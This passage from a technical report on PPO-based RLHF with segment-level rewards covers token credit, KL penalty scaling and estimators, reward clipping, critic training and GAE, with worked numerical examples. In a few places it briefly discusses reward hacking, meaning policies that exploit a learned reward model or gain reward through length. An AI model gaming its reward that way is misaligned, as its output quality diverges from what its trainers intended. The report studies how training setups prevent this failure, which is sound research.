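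The first part can't be right for undiluted returns. Last-token placement and the even split give a response the same total reward over the same number of tokens, so the average reward per token is the same. Suppose a 20-token segment gets a reward of −5. At γ = λ = 1, every token before the segment gets the full −5 under both placements, as does the segment's first token, where the policy chose to continue instead of stopping. Inside the segment, each token gets −5 with last-token placement, but the average is −2.6 with the even split. If anything, last-token placement penalizes the bad segment more.

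The explanation can work if λ is below 1 and the critic is weak. With λ = 0.95 and a critic that predicts zero, the token just before the bad segment gets −1.8 with last-token placement and −3.0 with the even split. The penalty would then be weaker because the reward is further away, not because of the zeros themselves. Yin and colleagues mostly use the default settings of their training library, OpenRLHF, and don't list γ or λ. Repeating the comparison at λ = 1 would test the explanation directly. If last-token placement still produced much longer replies, something else would have to be the cause, perhaps how well the critic fits each reward stream.

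Their explanation for repetition fits the credit table, where the first token of a four-token segment gets $4R$. But repetition also amplifies positive rewards, so it shortens replies only if the extra segments in long replies have negative rewards on balance. The ablation also changes two things at once, making rewards larger and giving long segments more weight. Dividing all repeated rewards by the average segment length would remove most of the increase in reward size and show how much harm the extra weight on long segments does.

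### Uneven splits

An even split treats "and" and "gas" as equally important. Yin and colleagues leave a better division to future work. Researchers have looked for one in several 2026 papers, mostly outside the standard PPO reward stream.

Measurements suggest that equal shares often differ greatly from how much each token affects the reward. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) uses the policy's own forward passes to estimate which tokens determine a reward. When the policy wrote database queries, 80% of a reward's measured effect fell on 26% to 29% of the tokens. When it called software tools, 80% fell on 13% to 15%. For a rule that the response must end with a certain phrase, the phrase made up 4% of the tokens but accounted for 40% of the effect. These tasks have strict formats, and the effect may be less concentrated in ordinary prose.

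Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, derive the weights from the reward model. A token's influence is the change in the step's reward when a neutral padding token replaces it. Computing this exactly would take one run of the reward model per token, so they approximate it for all tokens at once, with $e_i$ for the token's embedding and $e_\varnothing$ for the padding token's:

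$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R^{\top} (e_i - e_\varnothing), \qquad w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}, \qquad r_i = R\,(1 + \eta\, w_i)$$

Each token gets the full step reward plus a bonus proportional to its influence, with η = 0.5 by default. The weights use the size of the influence but not its sign, so in a bad step, a token that improved the score can get one of the heaviest penalties. A signed version fixes this but scored lower (52.6% against 53.8%).

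They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and averaged its accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy was 48.0% with outcome rewards alone, 50.6% when each token also got its step's reward, and 53.8% with the influence weights. Repeating the step's reward on every token is harmless here because they add $r_i$ directly to each token's advantage and don't sum it over later tokens. Each token therefore gets $R$ from its own step, as in the last-token row of the credit table.

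The gain from the weights is surprisingly large for such a small change. In a step of 100 tokens, the average weight is 0.01, so the average token's reward rises by half a percent. Even a token with a fifth of all the influence gets only 1.1 times the step reward. At η = 0.25, which halves these increases, accuracy was still 53.5%. Changing the neutral token from padding to an end-of-turn marker mattered more, lowering accuracy to 50.3%, slightly below plain repetition. Each setting has only one result, so some of the gain may be variation between training runs.

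*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) learns the weights instead. The method first divides a whole-response reward among sentences. A small network then takes each token's hidden state and outputs positive weights that add up to one within each sentence. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the full method won 54.5% of comparisons against a version with uniform weights within sentences and lost 35.4%. With a reward model as the judge, it won 49.5% and lost 44.6%. In practice the weights multiply PPO's advantages, so the experiment doesn't test an uneven split of the rewards.

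Another reason for caution about these learned weights is that the network has no labels for token importance and trains jointly with the policy. If it minimizes the paper's policy loss, $-A \log \pi$ for each token, then the loss for a sentence with a positive reward is lowest when all the weight is on the token to which the policy already assigns the highest probability. That token is often a predictable function word.

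Chen and colleagues also compared their method, S2T-RLHF, with two that divide a whole-response reward directly among tokens. ABC uses the reward model's attention weights, and SCAR uses Shapley values, a game-theory measure of each participant's marginal contribution. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, S2T-RLHF beat ABC by 51.5% to 38.0%, while SCAR came closer, winning 43.1% of its comparisons with S2T-RLHF. They also found that reweighting tokens without first dividing the reward among sentences made early training less stable under aggressive settings. They attribute this to noise, since people's preferences are about whole responses and give little information about single tokens.

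Splitting rewards with better weights would not remove the gradient bias in PPO. Influence, attention and Shapley values all depend on the finished text, so the share given to "yeast" would still depend on "gas". Suppose an influence method gave the six tokens of the middle segment weights of 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The return of "gas" would be 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which is better than −0.33 but below the 0.5 it gets with last-token placement. Only putting all the weight on the last token guarantees every token its full credit.

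### Rewards for single tokens

If every segment has one token, last-token placement, even split and repetition are identical and the bias disappears, provided that each score depends only on the text so far. But the reward model then has to judge fragments, which is difficult. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a policy repeated a sentence about earthquakes several times. Their segment-level model gave the repetitions low rewards, while a token-level model still gave high rewards to some of the repeated tokens.

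Token rewards nevertheless did better than a single reward on the other two models. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval rose from 19.39% to 22.48% for a fine-tuned Phi3.1-mini and from 21.20% to 23.84% for Llama-3-8B. Segment rewards with an even split did better still, at 26.19% and 25.11%, though their lead over token rewards on Llama-3-8B is within the margin of error.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, tried to give a token-level reward model better data. They had Claude 2 make small improvements to rejected responses, so that the edits would mark which words were wrong. PPO with the resulting token rewards won 51.6% of comparisons with a reference model, and PPO with one reward per response, trained on the same edited data, won 51.2%. Each figure has a margin of 1.8 points, so the experiment shows no clear benefit from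 token rewards. Most of the improvement over ordinary RLHF, which won 46.5%, came from the data. Training took 2 hours with token rewards and 4 hours with ordinary RLHF, but the edited data may explain that difference too.

The best evidence for rewards inside a segment comes from Zhong and colleagues. They first trained a model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Each token's reward is then

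$$r_i = \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid s_i)}$$

and a small whole-response reward goes on the last token, which they say keeps responses from becoming extremely long or short. They kept these token rewards and changed only where the trainer put them. Training started from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B:

| Placement of the DPO rewards | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, style-controlled |
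|---|---|---|
| On each token | 27.00% | 20.3% |
| Summed at the end of each sentence | 23.77% | 19.0% |
| Summed at the end of the response | 21.09% | 13.1% |

Here the denser placement did better on both benchmarks, even with the corrections for length and style. This result doesn't carry over to the even split. The log-ratio for "yeast" depends only on the text up to "yeast", so its reward is correct for that token, and later tokens still get their full credit. An even split adds no information about the individual tokens, and its shares depend on words the policy has not yet written.

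Zhong and colleagues also ran a version that subtracts the sum of the DPO rewards from the last token's reward, so that each response's total equals its whole-response reward. This version, a form of potential-based shaping, scored 27.52% on AlpacaEval and 19.2% on Arena-Hard, close to the version that kept the DPO total. The similar scores suggest that most of the benefit came from earlier feedback rather than from a change in the objective.

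The same idea would allow an uneven split of segment rewards without the gradient bias, though this derivation is untested. It requires training a model to predict a segment's final reward $R$ from unfinished text. If $P_i$ is the prediction after token $i$ of $n$, the first token gets $P_1$, each middle token gets the change $P_i - P_{i-1}$, and the last token gets $R - P_{n-1}$. The shares add up to $R$, and each depends only on text already written.

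Suppose the predictions for the middle bread segment are 0.3 after "yeast", then 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 after "releases". "Gas" brings the segment reward to 1.0 and gets a share of 0.3, the same as in the influence example. But "gold" would have brought it to −1.0 and got −1.7. The two choices differ by the full 2.0, compared with 0.33 under the even split. A poor predictor would add noise to the token rewards but would not change the objective. This method also requires training another model, whose function overlaps with the critic's.

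## Setting the KL penalty against segment rewards

So far the token rewards come only from the reward model. The trainer should subtract the KL penalty last, after normalizing the segment scores and placing them on tokens. The penalty for each token is β times its log-ratio. It should stay unnormalized so that β has a fixed meaning, the amount of segment reward subtracted per unit of log-ratio.

Dividing the combined token rewards by their standard deviation would change the effective KL coefficient. With a standard deviation of 0.6, β = 0.01 would act like 0.017. Centring the combined rewards is worse because it can reward the policy for length. If the KL penalty averages 0.03 per token, removing that average adds 0.03 to every token's reward. A token on which the policy and the reference model agree then receives 0.03 instead of zero, and 100 such tokens add up to 3.0.

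### The penalty on the bread answer

Suppose the log-ratio is 0.1 on each of the 12 tokens, which means that the policy gives each token a probability about 10% higher than the reference model does. The total log-ratio is 1.2, so the whole answer pays 0.012 at β = 0.01 and 0.36 at β = 0.3, against a total segment reward of 1.0. Single tokens receive:

| Token | Last token, β = 0.01 | Last token, β = 0.3 | Even split, β = 0.01 | Even split, β = 0.3 |
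|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | −0.001 | −0.030 | 0.249 | 0.220 |
| , | 0.499 | 0.470 | 0.249 | 0.220 |
| yeast, eats, sugar, and, releases (each) | −0.001 | −0.030 | 0.166 | 0.137 |
| gas | 0.999 | 0.970 | 0.166 | 0.137 |
| that, lifts, dough (each) | −0.001 | −0.030 | −0.126 | −0.155 |
| . | −0.501 | −0.530 | −0.126 | −0.155 |
| Whole answer | 0.988 | 0.640 | 0.988 | 0.640 |

When each segment's reward goes on its last token, nine of the twelve tokens receive only the KL penalty, but their returns still include later segment rewards. At β = 0.3 and γ = 1, the return of "eats" is 0.5 minus nine penalties of 0.03, or 0.23.

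### Why β does not carry over from response-level rewards

Suppose a longer response has 20 segments of 15 tokens each, again with a log-ratio of 0.1 on every token. The total log-ratio is 30, so the penalty at β = 0.01 is 0.3. If training has raised one normalized response-level reward by 0.5, the penalty offsets 60% of the gain. If training has instead raised each of the 20 normalized segment rewards by 0.5, the total gain is 10 and the penalty offsets 3% of it, so the same β is 20 times weaker relative to the reward.

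The theory of KL-regularized reinforcement learning gives the same factor. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, state the optimal policy token by token. For whole responses with total reward $S(y)$ it is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(S(y)/\beta\big)$$

The optimum depends only on the ratio of reward to β, so multiplying every reward by 20 has the same effect as dividing β by 20. At β = 0.3, a reward advantage of 0.5 multiplies a response's odds against another response by about 5. An advantage of 10 multiplies them by about 300 trillion, which leaves the reference model with almost no influence.

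The factor of 20 assumes that all the segments improve together. If segment rewards vary independently of one another, the standard deviation of their sum is only √20, or about 4.5, times that of a single segment. Early in training, when most differences between responses are of this kind, β may be only 4 or 5 times too weak. It gets closer to 20 times too weak as the policy learns habits that raise the reward of every segment, so no single correction factor fits the whole run.

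The formula also describes only the policy that training would converge to, not how training gets there. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a lower β with reference resets, in which the current policy periodically replaces the reference model. In theory, $k$ rounds of training with resets lead to the same policy as one round at β/$k$. In the experiments, both methods reached similar reward model scores, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. Two setups with the same effective β can therefore produce policies of different quality.

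### Dividing by the number of segments or retuning β

Either remedy restores the balance between reward and penalty in the 20-segment example, but the two treat length differently. The last column of the table shows what happens if the policy adds a 21st segment that also has a reward of 0.5, assuming the new segment leaves the response-level reward unchanged.

| Setting | Gain in reward | KL charge | Net effect of a 21st segment |
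|---|---|---|---|
| Response-level reward, β = 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.015 |
| Sum of segment rewards, β = 0.01 | 10 | 0.3 | +0.485 |
| Sum divided by the response's own T, β = 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.015 |
| Sum of segment rewards, β = 0.2 | 10 | 6 | +0.200 |

Dividing by the response's own number of segments, $T$, turns the sum into an average, so another segment of the same quality earns nothing. It even costs a little, because its 15 tokens carry KL charges. (At the exact optimum this cost disappears, since a response's total log-ratio there depends only on its reward and the prompt, but a real run stops well short of that.)

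Raising β to 0.2 still leaves the segment rewards summed, so another segment raises the total if its reward exceeds the KL penalty on its tokens. That penalty is 0.3 here and was 0.015 at β = 0.01. The larger β therefore discourages padding with weak segments, but longer responses still score higher when their segments are good. Dividing every response's reward by a constant 20 would have the same effect as raising β, because only dividing by each response's own $T$ changes how long and short responses compare.

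*PageLLM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a recommender system using PPO with a KL penalty. Its reward is the average of the item scores along a list plus a score for the whole page. The lists have a set length, so averaging only keeps the item scores on a scale comparable with the page score. The paper therefore offers little evidence about averaging when the policy chooses the length of the text.

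A trainer can also set β by choosing a KL target, then raising β when the measured KL is above the target and lowering it when the KL is below. The size of the rewards then hardly matters, because β adjusts to it. The target can apply to the total KL of a response or to the average per token. With a log-ratio of 0.1 per token, a 300-token response has a total of 30 and a 600-token response has 60. A controller that holds the total at 30 would raise β as responses got longer, while one that holds the average per token would leave β alone. In both cases the trainer still has to choose the target value, and changing β during training changes the rewards that the critic has to predict.

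### The settings in published experiments

| Experiment | β with one reward per response | β with segment rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, detoxification | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Wu and colleagues, question answering | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Yin and colleagues, all runs | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Wu and colleagues searched the same three values, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, for every version, and the choice moved in opposite directions in their two tasks. (The searches also changed λ.)

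In detoxification, a higher β gave more fluent but more toxic text, and the researchers chose β so that both versions had similar perplexity, not to minimize toxicity. The value of 0.1 therefore suggests that the policy with sentence rewards stayed fluent under a weaker penalty, perhaps because those rewards changed fewer words unrelated to toxicity. A larger reward total can't explain the value, because the two versions' totals differed only by a constant.

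In question answering, the rewards for relevance and facts grow with the number of segments, so the scaling argument predicts a higher β for the fine-grained version. The fine-grained version did use a higher β, but this is weak support because the two versions used different reward models with different scales. The search also covered only a threefold range, so it could not have revealed a twentyfold effect, and three of the four chosen values lie at an end of that range.

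Yin and colleagues kept OpenRLHF's default KL penalty coefficient of 0.01 for response, sentence, segment and token rewards. A response has many more tokens than segments, so its summed token rewards can rise much further, and their comparison of reward densities therefore also compares effective penalties. The weak penalty did no obvious harm to the model's general abilities. Across six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the policy with segment rewards averaged 70.98, compared with 70.79 for the starting model and 70.29 for the policy with one reward per response. Its score rose from 81.6 to 86.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and fell from 64.76 to 62.71 on ARC, a set of science questions. These tests would not detect a policy that had learned to exploit its reward model in conversation, which is the failure the penalty is meant to prevent.

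The β values of 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.01 can't be compared directly either. In detoxification the reward lies between 0 and 1, so at β = 0.1 a 0.2 fall in toxicity offsets the penalty on a total log-ratio of 2. If a normalized total reward rises by 10, the gain at β = 0.01 offsets the penalty on a total log-ratio of 1,000. Neither paper tested a wide range of β with normalized segment rewards, so the best value for such rewards is unknown.

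### Reward clipping

A reward clip limits values to a fixed range, and its effect depends on when it is applied. Suppose the range is ±5 and a 20-token segment has a reward of −8. Clipping token rewards changes the −8 to −5 if the whole reward is on the last token, but does nothing if the reward is split evenly, because each token gets only −0.4. Clipping the segment reward before placing it gives a total of −5 either way. Clipping the response's total reward can erase real progress, since 20 segments that each improve by 0.5 add up to 10, which the clip cuts to 5. If the clip is applied after the KL penalty, drifting further from the reference model doesn't lower the reward of a token already at the lower bound.

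Clipping difference rewards breaks their telescoping sum. If a response's prefix score rises by 4, rises by 4 again and then falls by 8, the score ends where it began and the total reward should be zero. Clipping each difference to ±5 makes the total 4 + 4 − 5 = 3, and the policy could repeat the cycle to earn more. It is safer to clip the prefix scores before taking differences.

Yin and colleagues list clipping settings for the policy and value losses but none for the reward. Since they mostly kept OpenRLHF's defaults, any reward clip in their version of the library would have applied to their runs too. Defaults can change between versions, so the installed OpenRLHF or TRL code is the best place to check for a reward clip, its bounds and the line that applies it.

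### KL in the reward or in the loss

Some trainers take the KL term out of the reward and add it to the loss, where gradients flow through it. Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that an accurate estimate of the KL divergence can have the wrong gradient when a trainer differentiates it as a loss.

Two estimates of the KL divergence are common. K1 is the log-ratio from the penalty formula. K3 is $r - 1 - \log r$, where $r$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. Both average to the KL divergence over the policy's samples, but K3 is never negative and usually varies less. GRPO popularized putting K3 in the loss.

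To see how the penalties differ, suppose the policy chooses between two tokens, "gas" and "gold", and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. The table shows the average gradient of each penalty with respect to the logit of "gas", the raw score that sets its probability. A positive number means that training pulls the policy back towards the reference model. The gradients were derived for this report. The last column gives what *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) reports from training language models with each penalty.

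| Penalty | Policy gives "gas" 0.6 | Policy gives "gas" 0.99 | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.097 | 0.045 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.003 | −0.445 | Collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 0.100 | 0.490 | Stable |

K1 in the reward gives the true gradient of the KL divergence. K1 in the loss gives a gradient that averages zero whatever the reference model prefers, so it adds noise without holding the policy back. K3 in the reward pushes the policy in the wrong direction. When the policy gives "gas" a probability of 0.99, the penalty is 0.19 for "gas" and 45 for the now rare "gold", so the policy avoids "gold" even more. K3 in the loss pushes in the right direction but gives the gradient of a different divergence, which pulls the policy back much harder once it has nearly dropped an option.

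Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with β from 0.05 to 1. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every value. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable, and K1 in the reward did better. With Qwen at β = 0.05, its relative advantage over K3 in the loss averaged 6.2% on mathematics tests and 19.1% on university physics, chemistry and biology questions. With Llama, the averages were 15.9% and 3.7%.

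Lower values of β also gave better results in these experiments, but this may not hold for segment rewards. The experiments used a check of the final answer as the reward, which is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, and they had no value function.

A third estimate, K2, is half the squared log-ratio. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that K2 in the loss has an unbiased gradient if the samples come from the current policy. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) also favors K2, after K3 in the loss produced severe gradient spikes. The diffusion work computes the estimate for whole sequences, so the ratio in K3 is a product over many tokens and can become very large. This may explain why its results differ from the stable runs of Shah and colleagues.

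PPO reuses each batch, so none of these gradients is exactly right after the first update. Shah and colleagues tested much staler samples, with generation and training running in parallel, and the same two versions stayed stable.

For PPO with segment rewards, the case for leaving K1 in the reward is fairly strong. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives that K1 used this way gives the usual KL-regularized objective when the samples come from the current policy. A token's return also includes the KL penalties on all later tokens, so a token that leads the policy into unusual text is penalized partly for that text. A per-token KL term in the loss covers only the current token, and Tang and Munos call the resulting gradient partial at best.

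If the trainer standardizes advantages, moving the penalty from the reward to the loss also changes the effect of β. Standardizing scales a penalty in the reward along with the reward itself, so the twentyfold imbalance remains. If the penalty is in the loss, standardizing scales only the reward, and a β tuned for response-level rewards needs less retuning. The drawback of keeping the penalty in the reward is that the critic must predict future KL penalties as well as future segment rewards.

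## Fitting the value function and computing advantages

After subtracting the KL penalty, the trainer turns the token rewards into advantages, which requires a critic that fits the new reward stream. The examples below omit the KL penalty and set γ = 1 to make the effect of the segment rewards easier to see.

### What the critic has to predict

For responses like the one in the KL example, with 20 segments of 15 tokens and an average reward of 0.5 per segment, the expected return at the start is 10. With last-token placement, it stays at 10 until the first segment is complete, then drops to 9.5 and continues down in steps. With an even split, it falls by about 0.033 at every token. If segments had negative rewards on average, the expected return would rise through the response instead.

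For token $i$ of an $n$-token segment with reward $R$, let $F$ be the sum of all later segment rewards. The two value functions are

$$V_{\text{last}}(s_i) = \mathbb{E}[R + F \mid s_i], \qquad V_{\text{even}}(s_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{n-i+1}{n}\,R + F \,\Big|\, s_i\right]$$

The value functions for last-token placement and an even split agree at the first token of every segment and differ inside it. With last-token placement, the critic has to detect the end of a segment, because the value drops there all at once. This is easy when the segment ends at a full stop. Yin and colleagues cut segments by entropy, so the ends have no visible mark, but each cut depends only on the reference model's next-token distribution given the text so far. A critic that starts from the same language model should be able to learn where the cuts fall. With an even split, missing a boundary causes little error,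 but the critic has to predict the length of the current segment.

Under both placements, the critic also has to predict how many segments remain. If it predicts 15 more segments and 20 follow, its value estimate is too low by 2.5, which is more than the usual difference between an ordinary segment and a very good one. This error matters less at the start of training if the normalizer has centred the policy's own segment rewards on zero, since average segments then add nothing to the return, but it matters more as the policy improves. Dividing each segment reward by the number of segments in the response would keep the expected return at the start of the response near 0.5, but the critic would still have to estimate how much of the response is left.

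### Which returns to train it on

Many PPO implementations train the critic towards the advantage plus the old prediction, $A_t + V_{\text{old}}(s_t)$. At λ = 1, this target is the actual return. When λ is below 1, the target mixes actual rewards with the critic's later predictions, which makes it inaccurate while those predictions are still bad.

In the 20-segment example, the critic should learn a value of 10 for the first token. If it starts by predicting zero everywhere and λ = 0.95, the first token's initial target is only 0.45 with last-token placement and 0.67 with an even split. Later rounds raise the target as better predictions spread back from the end. A response-level reward on token 300 has much less effect, because its weight in the first token's target is 0.95²⁹⁹, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

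*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) identifies this decay of the reward signal as one of two main reasons why PPO fails on long chains of thought. Its method, VC-PPO, computes GAE separately for the critic's targets and the policy's advantages, so each can have its own λ. With segment rewards, a trainer could keep a lower λ for the policy and use λ = 1 for the critic, which makes the critic's first target the actual return (10 on average). The critic's targets would then be noisier, but correct on average from the first round.

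In the target formula that Wu and colleagues print, an old value prediction takes the place of the last token's reward. Taken literally, the formula would leave a single response-level reward, which falls on the last token, out of the critic's training. This may only reflect how they number the steps, but anyone reimplementing the method should check that the target includes the last token's reward.

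### The spread of returns and value clipping

Summing segment rewards makes returns vary more as well as shifting their average. If each segment reward has a standard deviation of 1 and any two have correlation ρ, the return over $K$ remaining segments has standard deviation

$$\sqrt{K\,\big(1 + (K-1)\rho\big)}$$

| Segments remaining | Independent rewards | Correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
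| 5 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 23.2 |

The segment rewards in a response are likely to be somewhat correlated, since a policy that interprets the question correctly tends to write several good segments in a row. A good critic can predict part of the spread in returns from the prompt and the opening of the response, but the rest is noise. Because the critic minimizes squared errors, the early tokens of long responses dominate its loss.

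A normalized response-level reward has a standard deviation near 1, and default critic settings suit targets of about that size. One such setting is value clipping, which limits how far a prediction moves in one round. In its usual form, with $c$ for the clip, the loss is

$$L_V = \max\Big[\big(V - V^{\text{targ}}\big)^2,\ \big(V_{\text{old}} + \text{clip}(V - V_{\text{old}}, -c, c) - V^{\text{targ}}\big)^2\Big]$$

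Once a prediction has moved by $c$ towards its target, the second term is larger and no longer changes, so the gradient becomes zero. Yin and colleagues use the default $c$ = 0.2 for response-level rewards and 0.25 for segment and token rewards. They don't explain the change or report a comparison.

The clip's increase from 0.2 to 0.25 is small compared with the increase in the spread of returns. The main policy's replies on Arena-Hard averaged 593 tokens, or 27 to 59 segments of 10 to 22 tokens each. Even with independent rewards, returns from the start of such a reply would have a standard deviation of 5 to 8. A prediction that moves by 0.25 per round needs 40 rounds to rise from 0 to 10, while one that moves by 0.2 needs three to rise from 0 to 0.5. Predictions can move further than the clip suggests, because updates for one token also affect predictions for others, and the expected return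 rises gradually as the policy improves, but a slow critic is still a plausible fault in a run with many segments. The trainer can widen the clip in proportion to the measured standard deviation of the returns, or divide all rewards and β by one constant so that the returns suit the default clip.

### Where the critic starts

Yin and colleagues start the critic from the same language model as the policy, so it has to learn from scratch to predict the sum of segment rewards. They train it with a learning rate of 9 × 10⁻⁶, 18 times the policy's. Starting from the segment-level reward model would not necessarily be better, because the reward model estimates the score of one segment, while the critic has to estimate the sum over all the segments still to come.

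*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* also attributes PPO's failures to a poorly initialized value model. It finds that pretraining the value model to match the starting policy keeps the policy from losing its chain-of-thought pattern. VC-PPO clearly outperformed ordinary PPO on mathematics, programming and science questions, and ablations showed that both pretraining and the separate GAE computations mattered. These were long reasoning tasks, so the result may not carry over to chat responses of a few hundred tokens.

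The same precaution takes little extra work with segment rewards. Before the first policy update, the trainer can sample responses from the starting policy, score them, normalize and place the rewards exactly as in PPO, and fit the critic to the returns until its error on fresh responses stops falling. The placement has to match because a critic fitted to rewards spread evenly over each segment's tokens would predict the wrong values inside every segment if PPO put each reward on the segment's last token.

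Coherent prefix scores could also be a starting point for the value function. In Nikulkov's PPO runs, even a frozen copy of the reward model worked as the value function. Using one model for both roles reduced peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, and the trained policy was just as good. His runs gave a single reward at the end, so the expected final score was also the expected return, which would not be true with summed segment scores.

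For rewards that are differences between prefix scores, a small correction is enough (this is a derivation, and nobody seems to have tested it). Let $v_i$ be the prefix score at the current token and $R_{k-1}$ the score at the last completed segment boundary. The differences still to come add up to the final score minus $R_{k-1}$. If the prefix score equals the expected final score, the value with last-token placement is therefore

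$$V(s_i) = v_i - R_{k-1}$$

At a boundary this value is zero, however many segments remain. The critic would no longer have to predict the length of the response.

### GAE on the bread answer

In the simplest case, the critic predicts zero everywhere. Each token's prediction error then equals its reward, and the advantage of "yeast", the third token, is a weighted sum of the rewards from that token onward.

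With last-token placement, the middle segment's reward of 1.0 falls on "gas", five tokens away, and the last segment's reward of −0.5 is nine tokens away. At λ = 1 the advantage is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.50. At λ = 0.95 it is 0.95⁵ × 1.0 − 0.95⁹ × 0.5 = 0.46. The even split also gives 0.50 at λ = 1, but it gives 0.54 at λ = 0.95 because some of the positive reward falls on earlier tokens.

These figures suggest that λ below 1 throws away part of the later rewards. It does so only because the critic predicts nothing. Rearranging the GAE formula at γ = 1 gives

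$$A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{N-t} \lambda^k \big[\, r_{t+k} + (1-\lambda)\, V(s_{t+k+1}) \,\big] - V(s_t)$$

At λ = 0.95, a reward 20 tokens away has a direct weight of only 0.36 in a token's advantage. The other 0.64 goes to the critic's predictions at the tokens in between, which already include that reward if the critic is good. With an exact critic, a token's average advantage is the same at every λ, as long as each reward depends only on text already written.

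The table illustrates the difference with a plausible critic, giving its value before each token and the resulting prediction error. The critic's predictions rise from 0.3 after "yeast" to 0.7 after "releases", as in the earlier example of an uneven split. It predicts an ordinary ending with a reward of zero until the ending begins to go badly.

| Token | Value, last token | Value, even split | Error, last token | Error, even split |
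|---|---|---|---|---|
| yeast | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| eats | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| sugar | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| and | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| releases | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gas | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| that | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| lifts | −0.10 | −0.08 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| dough | −0.30 | −0.15 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| . | −0.40 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

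For "gas" with last-token placement, the error is the reward of 1.0, plus a next value of 0, minus the prediction of 0.70. Adding up the errors with weights of λ gives these advantages:

| Token and placement | Zero critic, λ = 1 | Zero critic, λ = 0.95 | Plausible critic, λ = 1 | Plausible critic, λ = 0.95 | Plausible critic, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yeast, last token | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
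| yeast, even split | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| gas, last token | 0.50 | 0.59 | −0.20 | −0.14 | 0.30 |
| gas, even split | −0.33 | −0.27 | −0.45 | −0.41 | 0.05 |

With last-token placement, "yeast" gets a positive advantage even at λ = 0, although its reward is zero. Its advantage is 0.10 because the predicted return rose by that amount when the policy wrote the word.

The row for "gas" with last-token placement shows why a λ below 1 can be useful. By the critic's estimate, the word improved the answer by 0.30, but its advantage at λ = 1 is −0.20 because that figure also includes an ending that turned out worse than expected. Good and bad endings would cancel out over many samples, but in a single batch they add noise, and a lower λ removes some of it.

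Lowering λ makes the advantages depend more on the critic. An error $e$ in $V(s_t)$ changes the advantage at token $t$ by $-e$ whichever token the policy chooses, so it adds noise but no bias. The same error also enters the previous token's advantage, with a weight of 1 − λ. It can do more harm there, because the choice of the previous token determines which state's error enters the advantage. This weight is 0 at λ = 1, 0.05 per state at λ = 0.95, and 1 at λ = 0.

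### Choosing λ

A common rule of thumb is that GAE uses rewards from about the next 1/(1 − λ) tokens and relies mostly on the critic beyond that. The table shows what this means for the first token of a segment whose reward is placed on its last token, and for the first token of a 200-token response with one reward at the end.

| λ | Reach in tokens | Direct weight, 10-token segment | Direct weight, 22-token segment | Direct weight, reward at token 200 |
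|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.00004 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.002 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.14 |

At λ = 0.95, GAE spans one or two segments of 10 to 22 tokens, and a token's effect on later rewards enters its advantage mainly through the critic's value estimates. With a response-level reward, almost all tokens in a long response would depend mainly on the critic for their advantages.

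Wu and colleagues tried λ values of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 for every version of their system. In both detoxification and question answering, they chose 0.95 for segment rewards and 0.99 for response-level rewards, although their choices of β differed between the tasks. The lower λ for segment rewards is consistent with the table, since a reward that arrives sooner has to be carried back over fewer tokens. Their critics were smaller than their policies (GPT-2 base for a GPT-2 large policy, and T5-base for T5-large), so a modest critic was evidently good enough for λ = 0.95.

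The evidence is limited because both chosen values of λ lie at an end of the range, so something below 0.95 or above 0.99 might have worked better. The search also varied β, the learning rate and the number of samples at the same time, and no results are reported for each λ. Still, 0.95 seems a good first value for segment rewards, and a run with λ = 1 seems a useful comparison when the critic's accuracy is in doubt.

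*VAPO* (2025), a PPO system for long reasoning, adopts value pretraining and the separate GAE computations from VC-PPO, and also adjusts λ to the length of each response. One simple length-based rule is λ = 1 − 1/(αL), where L is the response length in tokens and α is a constant. GAE's effective horizon then covers the same fraction of every response. At α = 0.1, a 200-token response gets λ = 0.95 and a 1,000-token response gets 0.99.

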